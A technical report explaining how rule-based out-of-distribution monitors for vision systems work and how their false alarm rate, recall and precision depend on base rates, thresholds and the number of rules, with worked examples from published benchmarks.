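# False alarms and recall in rule-based out-of-distribution detectors for vision systems

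## What a rule-based out-of-distribution detector does and how its alarms are scored

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a trained vision model and flags inputs that do not resemble the model's training data. Engineers put such detectors into driverless cars, drones and farm machines because a neural network returns an answer for any image, even one for which it has no right answer. A classifier that sorts images into 43 types of road sign will assign one of those types to a photograph of a dog. A rule-based detector flags inputs that violate explicit rules, such as a minimum brightness for the image or a requirement that anything classified as a stop sign be red. These detectors often catch most of the inputs they should, but they also flag a great many that were fine.

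The monitored model is the vision network that the detector protects. The monitor is the component that accepts or rejects an input or a prediction while the system runs. A rule is an explicit condition that raises an alarm when it is violated.

### One camera frame through the system

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how a frame is usually processed. The camera captures a digital image, and a pre-processing step may remove noise. The monitored model then makes predictions, such as a labelled box around each object, and a post-processing step deletes overlapping boxes on the same object. At one or more points in this process, the monitor checks values against its rules. If every rule holds, the prediction goes to the part of the system that steers and brakes. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm and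 the system switches to a fallback.

The monitor cannot compare the prediction with the truth, because nobody has labelled the scene in front of the car. Cheng and colleagues point out that a runtime check in ordinary software can often read the relevant state directly. In perception, that state, such as whether a pedestrian is there, is what the system is trying to determine. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error, such as disagreement with another sensor, an object that vanishes between two frames, or unusual values inside the network. Any of these signs can appear without an error, which results in a false alarm.

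The check also has to be quick. At ten frames a second, the rate in Cheng and colleagues' example, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres between frames. If the monitor takes too long to detect that the model has missed an object, even full braking won't prevent the collision.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most studies stop at raising an alarm and do not address what the system should do next. The system can switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect perception, hand control to a human driver, or brake. But a controller that works without learned perception is hard to design for a vehicle that steers by camera, a driver may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself a hazard. A milder fallback is to ignore the frame and wait for the next one. Ingibergsson,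 Kraft and Schultz (2017), in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*, grade a field robot's images as good, warning or bad, so that the robot can slow down in doubtful cases without stopping. When the alarm is false, any fallback reduces availability, the engineers' term for a system's readiness to deliver correct service.

### Where a rule can sit

A rule can test the image, the activations inside the network, or the prediction. An image rule uses only the pixels. Ingibergsson and colleagues, for example, check exposure by computing what share of the bins in an image's histogram hold more than 100 pixels. An activation rule uses the values of neurons in a hidden layer. For example, a box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each chosen neuron over the training data, widens that range by a small margin, and raises an alarm when any of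 these neurons has a value outside its range. A prediction rule tests whether outputs are consistent with each other or with known facts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024), for example, requires that anything classified as a stop sign also be red and octagonal, and uses separate networks, called concept detectors, to identify the colour and shape.

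Where a rule is applied limits what it can catch. A rule on the image is independent of the monitored model, so a separate team can write it, but it also contains no information about which images that model gets wrong. Ferreira and colleagues think input monitoring works well where engineers have clearly defined the operating conditions and the model is reliable within them. Activations carry much more information about how the model processes an image, but results vary with the layer and the dataset, and there is no settled guidance on which layer to monitor. A rule on the prediction tests the output that the rest of the system will act on, but the prediction gives it less detail to check.

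### Rules and learned scores

Most out-of-distribution detectors in the research literature use a continuous score instead of rules. They compute an outlier score D(x) for each input x, usually from statistics of the network's outputs or activations, and raise an alarm when D(x) reaches a threshold τ. A common baseline applies the softmax function, which turns the classifier's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and treats an input as suspect when the largest of them is low.

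In 2023, Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits, ran one on 10,000 pictures of clothing, and found that about 4,000 received a probability of 0.95 or more for some digit. They could filter out a large part of the clothing by dividing the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. These were toy datasets, but confident errors still occur. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic sign system on vehicle hardware that classified a decorative blue roadside board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. The board would probably have passed a rule about colour and shape too, since it resembled a direction sign in both.

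Rules and scores overlap. A sharpness rule also compares a number with a threshold, and a box monitor takes its ranges from training data. Rules differ from scores in that a person can state the condition and check it. By that standard the box monitor is a borderline case, because anyone can read a neuron's permitted range, but few neurons correspond to anything with a name. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches for farm machines. Its monitor estimates from the image how confident one can be that the perception system will function safely, and raises an alarm when the estimate falls below an explicit minimum performance threshold.

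Safety engineers want rules largely because certifiers often review code by reading it. Ingibergsson and colleagues argue that certifiers should be able to trace each hazard to the code that guards against it. For example, if the hazard is that the system fails to detect a person in an overexposed image, the safety goal is that exposure stays usable, and the safety function is a few lines that examine the histogram. A reviewer can read and judge those lines, which is hard to do with the weights of a trained network. The benefit for certification is plausible, but Ingibergsson and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

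Rules also make alarms easier to explain. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) complain that the usual detectors return a number without justification and offer no easy way to build in a fact such as that stop signs are red. With a logical rule, an engineer can read the reason for an alarm, for example that the classifier's output was "stop sign" and the colour detector's output was "blue". An engineer who disagrees with the rule can edit it without retraining the monitored model.

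If the monitor rejects every input that breaks any rule, adding a rule can create new alarms but never remove existing ones. Kirchheim and colleagues prove this for their logical rules and conclude that adding many concepts and constraints tends to make a system unusable, but not less safe. The safety claim assumes that rejecting an input is safe, which is not true if the fallback is an emergency stop in fast traffic. Ferreira and colleagues remark, based on a 2021 benchmark, that detectors tailored to one domain seem to produce more false positives. Kirchheim and Ortmeier came to regard strict rejection as unsuitable for many real applications and gave each rule a weight instead.

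### Four ways to describe an input

Deciding whether an alarm is false requires a standard for which inputs the monitor should reject. A traffic sign classifier can illustrate the four terms in use.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. For example, an ordinary photograph of a German stop sign is in-distribution for a classifier trained on German road signs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) notes that, strictly, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. In practice, researchers also count held-out test images from the same dataset.

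An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the training distribution, such as a blue stop sign or a type of sign missing from the training set. Guérin and colleagues distinguish novelty, where the correct label is not among the model's classes, from covariate shift, where the object is familiar but the image has changed, as with a stop sign in heavy fog. They also include adversarial attacks, which are alterations meant to make the model fail. Published experiments often use much cruder examples. In 2024, Kirchheim and colleagues tested their traffic sign rules on textures and other pictures unrelated to traffic, which are presumably easier to reject than a decorative board beside a road.

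The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. If the specification covers only daylight, a sharp photograph of a stop sign at midnight is outside the domain, even if the training set includes night scenes. A newly introduced type of sign may be OOD even on a sunny road well inside the domain. Engineers seldom write the domain down in full. Cheng and colleagues note that it is often implicit in the collected data, which makes it easy to confuse with the training distribution.

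An input is out-of-model-scope if the monitored model predicts it incorrectly, whatever distribution it comes from. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the correct answer. An everyday 30 km/h sign that the classifier labels as 80 km/h is out-of-model-scope even though it is in-distribution. Scope depends on the model, so retraining the classifier changes which inputs the monitor should reject. A foggy stop sign that the classifier still gets right is OOD but within scope, and researchers disagree about whether an alarm on it is false.

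### Counting the outcomes

Under any of these standards, every input falls into one of four cells. From here on, a positive is an input that the monitor should reject, as in Ferreira and colleagues' work.

| | The monitor should reject the input | The monitor should accept the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (TP): correct alarm | False positive (FP): false alarm |
| **No alarm** | False negative (FN): miss | True negative (TN): correct acceptance |

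The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of inputs the monitor should reject on which it raises an alarm. Another name is the true positive rate.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of inputs the monitor should accept on which it raises an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
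- Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), the weighted F-measure. A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision.

Suppose a monitor processes 1,000 frames and should reject 100 of them. It raises an alarm on 90 of those 100 and on 180 of the other 900. Recall is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.20. Precision is 90 / 270, or 0.33, so two alarms in three are false, and F1 is 0.49. The F-measure rises to 0.67 with β = 2 and drops to 0.38 with β = 0.5, so a weighted F-measure is hard to interpret when a paper doesn't report β.

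Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the monitor handles correctly, is an even worse guide. It is 0.81 in this example, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.90. Lee and colleagues report accuracies between 97.6% and 98.9% on 1,592 clear, dirty, foggy, rain-spotted and overexposed images. These error rates are low for a recent image monitor, but accuracy alone does not show how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are misses.

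Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that the monitor should reject (0.10 in the example). Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on it directly, and together they are the monitor's operating point at a given threshold. Changing the threshold to raise recall usually raises the false positive rate too.

Some papers reverse these terms. Ingibergsson and colleagues treat the usable image as the positive case, so a "false positive" in their 2017 tables is a bad image that the rule let through (a miss in the terms above), and a "false negative" is a false alarm. This reversal can greatly change how good a detector looks. With the terms reversed, the monitor in the example has a precision of 720 / 730, or 0.99, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.88, although it still raises two false alarms for every correct one.

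The false positive rate is one minus the reversed recall r. Recovering the recall defined above from r and the reversed precision p also requires the base rate b or the raw counts. Given b, that recall is 1 − r(1 − b)(1 − p) / (bp).

Some papers also contain misprints in their definitions. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), a preprint on out-of-model-scope detection, gives the true positive rate as TP / (TP + TN), which would change the recall in the example from 0.90 to 0.11. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input. Kirchheim and Ortmeier give the correct formula for it but reverse the two inputs in the sentence that introduces it.

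## Why high recall can come with low precision

A monitor can catch nearly every input it should reject, and most of its alarms can still be false. This is partly because acceptable inputs usually far outnumber inputs it should reject, so a small error rate on acceptable inputs produces many false alarms. Rule-based monitors often make this worse because they check many conditions and raise an alarm when any one fails.

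### The effect of the base rate

Call the base rate π and the recall R. Out of N inputs, the monitor should reject πN, and it raises a correct alarm on R × πN of them. It should accept the other (1 − π)N, and it raises a false alarm on a share of those equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)FPR)

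Suppose a monitor should reject only OOD frames, and 100 of 10,000 camera frames are OOD. With 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it raises 95 correct alarms on the OOD frames and 495 false alarms on the other 9,900, so its precision is 95 / 590, or 16.1%. Its F1 is 0.275, and its F2, which favours recall, is 0.48. If half the frames were OOD, the same monitor would have a precision and an F1 of 0.95.

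| Share of the 10,000 frames that are OOD | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95.0% | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 67.9% | 0.792 | 0.880 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16.1% | 0.275 | 0.480 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% | 0.037 | 0.087 |

The formula is easier to reason about as odds. The ratio of correct to false alarms equals π / (1 − π) multiplied by R / FPR. The first factor depends on where the system operates and the second on the monitor. In the example, the factors are 1/99 and 19, so there is about one correct alarm for every five false ones.

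When a monitor's recall is already high, raising it further adds little precision because recall cannot exceed 100%. Perfect recall would raise the precision in the example from 16.1% to 16.8%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5%, with recall still at 95%, would raise it to 65.7%. Computer security researchers met the same problem in the 1990s, since attacks make up a tiny share of network activity. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

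*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors for AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%. One has a precision of 0.57, while the other, an ensemble, has a precision of 0.13 because its false positive rate is 9.4 times as high. These figures imply that the ensemble's recall is only about 6% higher in relative terms, far too little to offset the extra false alarms.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

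Solving the formula for the false positive rate shows how much error a target precision P allows:

FPR = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

In the example, the false positive rate can be at most 0.96% for a precision of 50%. For a precision of 90%, it can be at most about 0.11%, or 11 false alarms in 9,900 acceptable frames. If OOD frames were ten times rarer, these limits would be about ten times lower.

Small false positive rates are hard to measure. The standard error of a measured rate p over n independent images is √(p(1 − p) / n). To measure a false positive rate of 5% with a standard error one tenth as large, an engineer needs about 1,900 acceptable images, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 100,000. Video requires even more frames, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and therefore far from independent.

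Wrong labels also limit measured precision. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined images from the ImageNet-1k validation set, 50,000 photographs that most large OOD benchmarks use as in-distribution data. They found 655 that clearly show something outside the dataset's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on all 655. A benchmark that used the original labels would count those alarms as false, giving a false positive rate of 1.3%, about twelve times the limit for 90% precision in the example.

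### When any one of many conditions can raise the alarm

A monitor with many rules has many chances to be wrong about each acceptable input. Suppose it checks d conditions, and each one fails on an acceptable input with probability ε. If the failures are independent, the input passes all d conditions with probability (1 − ε)^d, so the monitor as a whole has

FPR = 1 − (1 − ε)^d

If each condition independently has a 0.1% false positive rate, a detector that raises an alarm when any condition is violated has a false positive rate of 9.5% with 100 conditions and 63% with 1,000. A box monitor can easily have 1,000 conditions, since the range for each neuron is a separate condition.

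Extra conditions also raise recall, which is a reason to add them. Suppose each of the 100 conditions catches only 3% of the OOD inputs, again independently. Together they catch 95%, but the ratio of recall to false positive rate falls from 30 for a single condition to 10 for all 100. If 1% of inputs are OOD, precision therefore drops from 23% for one condition to 9% for the set.

Real conditions are rarely independent. A dark frame may break both a brightness rule and a contrast rule, and neurons in the same layer often respond to the same feature of an image. When conditions tend to fail on the same acceptable inputs, the false positive rate is lower than the formula gives. If the 100 conditions formed ten groups of ten, and the conditions in each group always failed together, the rate would be about 1%.

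Whatever the correlation between conditions, the total false alarm rate is at least the largest individual rate and at most the sum of the individual rates. For 100 conditions at 0.1% each, it is between 0.1% and 10%. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the upper limit, which is a cautious estimate when the correlation is unknown. Conditions that raise alarms on the same OOD inputs add little recall, so the best condition to add is one that catches new OOD inputs and whose false alarms fall on frames that already trigger a false alarm.

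The formula also gives the maximum error rate for each condition. To keep the whole monitor's false positive rate at 0.11% with 100 independent conditions, each may fail on only about one acceptable frame in 94,000. Few test sets are large enough to verify that for a single condition. An engineer can more realistically measure the false positive rate of the complete monitor on images that were not used to set its rules.

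### Moving along a curve and moving the curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve of a monitor with an adjustable threshold plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the monitor never raises an alarm, to the top right, where the threshold is so loose that it always does. Random alarms would give the diagonal between these corners, and a good monitor's curve rises steeply near the left edge.

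A rule with nothing to adjust gives a single point. An engineer can get a curve from a minimum-brightness rule by varying the limit, or from a box monitor by widening or narrowing the margin around its ranges.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds as the ROC curve. Changing the base rate, the share of inputs that are OOD, changes the precision-recall curve but not the ROC curve, as long as the kinds of input stay the same. A monitor that raises alarms at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so its precision-recall curve is a flat line at 0.5 when half the inputs are OOD and at 0.01 when 1% are.

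On an ROC plot, all operating points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner. If 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, a precision of 50% requires a recall 99 times the false positive rate. Every operating point at which at least half the alarms are correct therefore has a false positive rate of about 1% or less, which places it in a narrow strip along the left edge of the plot.

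Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve without changing the curve. Suppose the outlier scores of in-distribution and OOD frames are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD frames score 3.29 higher on average. A threshold of 1.64 above the in-distribution average then gives the operating point from the first example. Higher thresholds give the rest of this table, again for 10,000 frames with 1% OOD.

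| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 95.0% | 495 | 16.1% | 0.275 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 83.2% | 99 | 45.7% | 0.590 |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 76.2% | 49.5 | 60.6% | 0.675 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 57.9% | 9.9 | 85.4% | 0.690 |

A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the monitor then misses 42 of the 100 OOD frames instead of 5. To combine a recall of 95% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, the average scores would have to be 4.22 apart instead of 3.29. Increasing that separation takes better evidence, such as a more informative feature or a second sensor, because changing the threshold does not affect the scores.

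Rozumnyi and colleagues raised recall at the same false positive rate by giving detectors more evidence. They tested eight vision-language models, which can measure how closely an image matches any phrase, on their 655 images, with the false positive rate held at 5%. When the models used only the names of the 1,000 known classes, average recall was 22%, taking the best of seven scores for each model. The researchers then added names of things outside those classes and treated an image as suspect if it matched these better than the known names. Recall rose to 25% with 5,000 dictionary words unlike any known class, and to 41% with about 19,600 names of close relatives of the known classes, generated by a language model.

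Recall reached 86% when the detectors were given the correct names of the objects in the 655 images. Nobody could deploy that version, because it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar objects will appear. But the models were the same in every condition, so the low recall in the other conditions came mostly from what the detectors had to compare the images with.

### What AUROC does not show

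*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines the AUROC as the area under the ROC curve, which is the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. At a base rate of 1%, most of those rates are too high to be useful, and the range that matters, from 0 to 1%, contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. The monitor in the table above has an AUROC of 0.99, yet at its first threshold five in six alarms are false.

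Two detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different recall at low false positive rates. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 scores on images from a prototype industrial sorting machine. They included KNN, which measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and OpenMax, which recalibrates the classifier's outputs. On foods outside the training classes, the two had almost the same recall at a false positive rate of 5% (56.3% for KNN and 55.9% for OpenMax). At 1%, recall was 34.5% for KNN and 19.8% for OpenMax, although OpenMax had the higher AUROC.

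Test sets with similar AUROCs can differ widely in recall at the same false positive rate. For one of the strongest classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best AUROC was 84.2% on their own images and 83.3% on an older set called IN1k-OOD. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best recall was 35.0% on their images and 51.8% on IN1k-OOD. They picked the best of 21 detection scores separately for each figure, so the comparison is not of one fixed detector. Still, judged by AUROC alone, the two sets would seem about equally hard. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports a similar gap in reinforcement learning, where some detectors had a useful AUROC for particular anomalies but weak operating points overall.

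*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), whose metrics later papers widely adopted, already notes that the AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. It also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which accounts for the base rate. However, this is the base rate in the test set, which may be very different from the one on the road.

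### Two meanings of FPR@95

Most papers also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It describes one operating point, so it is more concrete than an area under a curve, but papers use the name for two different quantities. If OOD inputs are the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of acceptable inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD inputs. If in-distribution inputs are the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. Under the second definition, the false positive rate as this report uses the term is always 5%, and recall is 100% minus the reported figure.

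Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both definitions in the literature, along with papers that don't specify which they use. The confusion has continued. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the second definition and describe the accepted OOD inputs as false alarms, though an engineer would call them misses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, names OOD as the positive class but fixes the threshold where 95% of in-distribution data is classified correctly. Taken literally, every false positive rate it reports would be 5%, so its figures are presumably miss rates as well. Ferreira and colleagues use a clearer name, TPR@95TNR, for recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

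Another problem with the first definition is that setting the threshold requires OOD images. Researchers usually take them from the test set, so each test set gets its own threshold, whereas a deployed monitor uses one threshold for all inputs.

In 2023, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using a single threshold for each that fixed the false positive rate at 5%. ODIN had a recall of 95.7% on the Tiny ImageNet test set and 88.6% on LSUN, but only 49.1% on photographs of house numbers. SNGP had a recall of 95% on the house numbers, and its lowest was 85.9%, on Tiny ImageNet. Larger models have not closed such gaps. In the 2026 results from Rozumnyi and colleagues, recall at the same false positive rate ranges from 98.8% on photographs of plants to 35.0% on their own set, even with the best score chosen for each set.

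A single point such as FPR@95 also doesn't show how fast the curve rises around it. In the bell-curve example, the false positive rate at 95% recall is 5%. Accepting a recall of 83% would remove four fifths of the false alarms.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric that favors detectors whose error rates depend little on the exact threshold. They plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so a lower value is better. Two detectors with a perfect AUROC can get very different values if one separates the scores widely and the other barely does. They acknowledge the metric's weaknesses. It weights misses and false alarms equally, and stretching or squeezing the scores changes the result even when the detector could make exactly the same decisions. They recommend reporting it alongside error rates at one fixed threshold.

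### Why F-measures from different test sets are not comparable

The F-measure depends on precision and therefore on the base rate, which researchers choose when they set up a benchmark. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD image for every five in-distribution ones, while *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) used equal numbers. The example monitor, with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would have an F1 of 0.86 on the first mix and 0.95 on the second. A monitor that raised an alarm on every input would have an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced mix, well above the 0.275 that the example monitor has at a base rate of 1%.

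The size of a test set can reverse a ranking. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the same classifier on several OOD sets against the same 48,365 in-distribution images. Applying the precision formula to their results at a 5% false positive rate gives the following figures.

| Test set | OOD images | Base rate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 39.7% | 81.2% | 91.4% | 0.86 | 14.1% |
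| NINCO | 5,879 | 10.8% | 83.1% | 66.9% | 0.74 | 14.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 1.3% | 35.0% | 8.7% | 0.14 | 6.6% |

Recall is slightly higher on NINCO than on ImageNet-OOD, but F1 is much lower because NINCO contains fewer images. The difference in F1 nearly disappears at a common base rate. Recall on Fi-ImageNet-1k is low regardless of the dataset's size, but its small size exaggerates the gap in F1.

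A reader can make this correction for any paper that gives precision, recall and the base rate of its test set. With these values, the formula for the allowed false positive rate gives the monitor's actual false positive rate, and the precision formula then gives the precision at the base rate of interest. The result holds only if the new inputs are of the same kind as those in the test set. An F-measure alone is not enough, because many combinations of precision and recall produce the same value.

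### Recent image benchmarks at a fixed false positive rate

The latest results are for learned scores, but they indicate what current image detectors can achieve at a stated false alarm rate. Krumpl and colleagues trained classifiers on four food-sorting tasks and tested them on other foods and on foreign material such as glass and stones. They argue that rejecting 5% of good products is usually unacceptable in practice, and they also report results at 1%. The best score overall was GRAM, which uses activations from intermediate layers, and the baseline was the usual softmax score.

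| Recall on the sorting-machine images | At a false positive rate of 5% | At a false positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, other foods | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| GRAM, non-food objects | 80.3% | 63.1% |
| Softmax baseline, other foods | 31.2% | 12.2% |
| Softmax baseline, non-food objects | 39.4% | 17.5% |

If 1% of the items were other foods, GRAM's precision would be about 11% at the looser setting and 31% at the stricter one. Averages also hide high miss rates for some objects. In the almond-sorting task, at a false positive rate of 5%, GRAM missed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, though neither looks much like an almond to a person. It detected nearly every unrelated photograph from public datasets, so it would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark built from such pictures.

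In 2024, Lu and colleagues collected results on ordinary photographs for detectors based on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The best average recall over four test sets, converted to a false positive rate of 5%, was 82.5%. Two years later, the best classifier reached 35.6% and the best usable vision-language detector 48.8% on images from Rozumnyi and colleagues, which are harder because ImageNet's original annotators had mistaken every one of them for a known class. If 1% of images were out-of-distribution, only about 9% of that vision-language detector's alarms would be correct at the same false positive rate.

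An engineer also can't simply copy the winner from a benchmark. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the leading scores change with the network's architecture and with how far the new images are from the training data. Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM's recall at a false positive rate of 1% was far higher on a convolutional network than on a small transformer trained for the same tasks.

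## Rules on image quality

A rule on image quality can detect frames that are too dark, too blurred or mostly blocked. Many of its false alarms occur because it doesn't account for how much darkness or blur the monitored model can tolerate.

### Six rules for a farm camera

In 2017, Ingibergsson and colleagues wrote six rules for a forward-facing camera on a farm machine. Three use the image's histogram, which counts how many pixels fall into each range of brightness. The others measure fine detail, very dark or bright patches, and movement between frames. Each rule computes one number and compares it with a threshold to determine whether the image passes.

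| Rule | Number it computes | Example hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bins | Bins with more than 100 pixels / all bins | Poor exposure |
| Bin distribution | (Pixels in the fullest bin − pixels in the emptiest bin) / all pixels, ignoring bins with 100 pixels or fewer | Covered lens |
| Largest bin | Pixels in the fullest bin / all pixels | Poor exposure |
| High-pass energy | Energy after a high-pass filter / energy before it | Blur |
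| Largest dark or bright area | Pixels in the largest connected area darker than 10 or brighter than 245 | Overexposure |
| Optical flow | Image areas that moved by more than 0.2 / all areas | Stuck image |

A high-pass filter removes gradual changes in brightness and keeps fine detail, so a blurred image should lose most of its energy. Optical flow estimates how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. If nothing in the picture moves while the machine is driving, the camera may be sending the same frame repeatedly.

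Fixed pixel counts can cause problems even in rules this simple. The farm images came in two sizes, 752 × 480 and 1280 × 1024. A dark patch that fills the same share of the view has 3.6 times as many pixels in the larger size. A single limit on the patch's area is therefore much stricter for the camera with the larger images.

### Results on 406 images

Ingibergsson and colleagues picked 406 images at random from field recordings and graded them by hand for exposure, movement, sharpness, lens coverage and overall usability. They first gave each rule a single threshold and measured the area under its precision-recall curve. They counted good images as positives, so a rule that ranked images at random would have an area equal to the share of good images. These areas cannot be converted to the measures used in this report, but comparing them with the random value shows whether a rule does better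 than chance.

| Images to reject | Random | Filled bins | Bin distribution | Largest bin | High-pass energy | Dark area | Bright area | Optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness 1–2 of 5 | 0.857 | 0.913 | 0.855 | 0.738 | 0.988 | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.762 |
| Usability 1–2 of 5 | 0.837 | 0.904 | 0.837 | 0.748 | 0.983 | 0.790 | 0.756 | 0.755 |
| Coverage 1–5 of 10 (1 = fully covered) | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.946 | 0.834 | 0.804 | 0.795 |
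| Overexposed | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.734 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.941 |
| Underexposed | 0.828 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.670 | 0.981 | 0.635 | 0.596 | 0.581 |
| No movement | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.601 | 0.585 | 0.561 |

High-pass energy was the best rule for blur, as intended, and also for usability, lens coverage and underexposure. Optical flow was the worst rule for images without movement, the only hazard it was meant to catch. Its area of 0.561 there is far below the random value, perhaps because the threshold was applied in the wrong direction.

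The rules separated ruined images from the rest much better than they separated mediocre images from good ones. When only images with the top usability grade counted as good, the best area under the curve was 0.484, compared with 0.416 for random guessing. A strict limit would therefore reject many good images along with the mediocre ones.

Some of these figures are doubtful. Under the printed formulas, bin distribution and largest bin should give nearly the same number for most images, because the emptiest counted bin usually holds only a tiny share of the pixels. But their areas for underexposure are 0.952 and 0.670, so the code that produced them may differ from the formulas. The paper also gives two areas for high-pass energy on the same sharpness split, 0.9986 and 0.8554. The lower value matches the bin-distribution rule's area on a different split and is probably a copying error.

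### The warning zone and the soft boundaries

Ingibergsson and colleagues then added a second threshold to each rule, creating a warning rating between good and bad. For example, the largest-bin rule for sharpness rated an image bad if one bin held more than 51% of the pixels and good if no bin held more than 10.8%.

They also introduced soft boundaries, under which small scoring mistakes don't count as errors. Suppose a person grades lens coverage from 1 to 10, with 1–3 as bad, 4–7 as warning and 8–10 as good. If the rule rates a grade 3 image as a warning, this is an error under strict scoring but correct with a soft boundary of one grade. The same applies to a grade 4 image that the rule rates as bad.

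Soft boundaries change only the score, unlike the warning zone, which changes how the robot reacts. The rule rates every image as it did before, so the robot behaves the same way and raises the same false alarms. Some tolerance in the scoring is still reasonable when two people might grade the same image differently.

A fair test would score the same ratings with and without the tolerance. Ingibergsson and colleagues instead compared areas for one threshold with F1 scores for two thresholds and soft boundaries together, so readers cannot tell from their comparison which change helped. A monitor that accepts every image is also a useful comparison. The table gives precision and recall as the paper defines them, at the thresholds with the best F1.

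| Rule | Usability | Sharpness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled bins | 0.837 / 1.000 | 0.857 / 1.000 | 0.924 / 1.000 |
| Bin distribution | 0.837 / 1.000 | 0.902 / 0.951 | 0.926 / 1.000 |
| Largest bin | 0.983 / 1.000 | 0.990 / 0.993 | 0.928 / 1.000 |
| High-pass energy | 0.837 / 1.000 | 0.857 / 1.000 | 0.924 / 1.000 |
| Largest dark area | 0.905 / 0.989 | 0.901 / 0.995 | 0.938 / 0.997 |
| Largest bright area | 0.837 / 0.997 | 0.857 / 0.997 | 0.923 / 0.995 |
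| Optical flow | not tested | 0.940 / 0.940 | 0.909 / 0.798 |
| *Accepting every image* | 0.837 / 1.000 | 0.857 / 1.000 | 0.924 / 1.000 |

The false positive rate, which is one minus the recall in this table, is below 1% for most entries and reaches 20% for optical flow on covered lenses. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a rule works well, because seven of the 20 results are identical to accepting every image, which produces no alarms, false or correct. Another four have a lower F1 than accepting every image. High-pass energy, the best rule for blur with a single threshold, is among the rules that never raise an alarm here.

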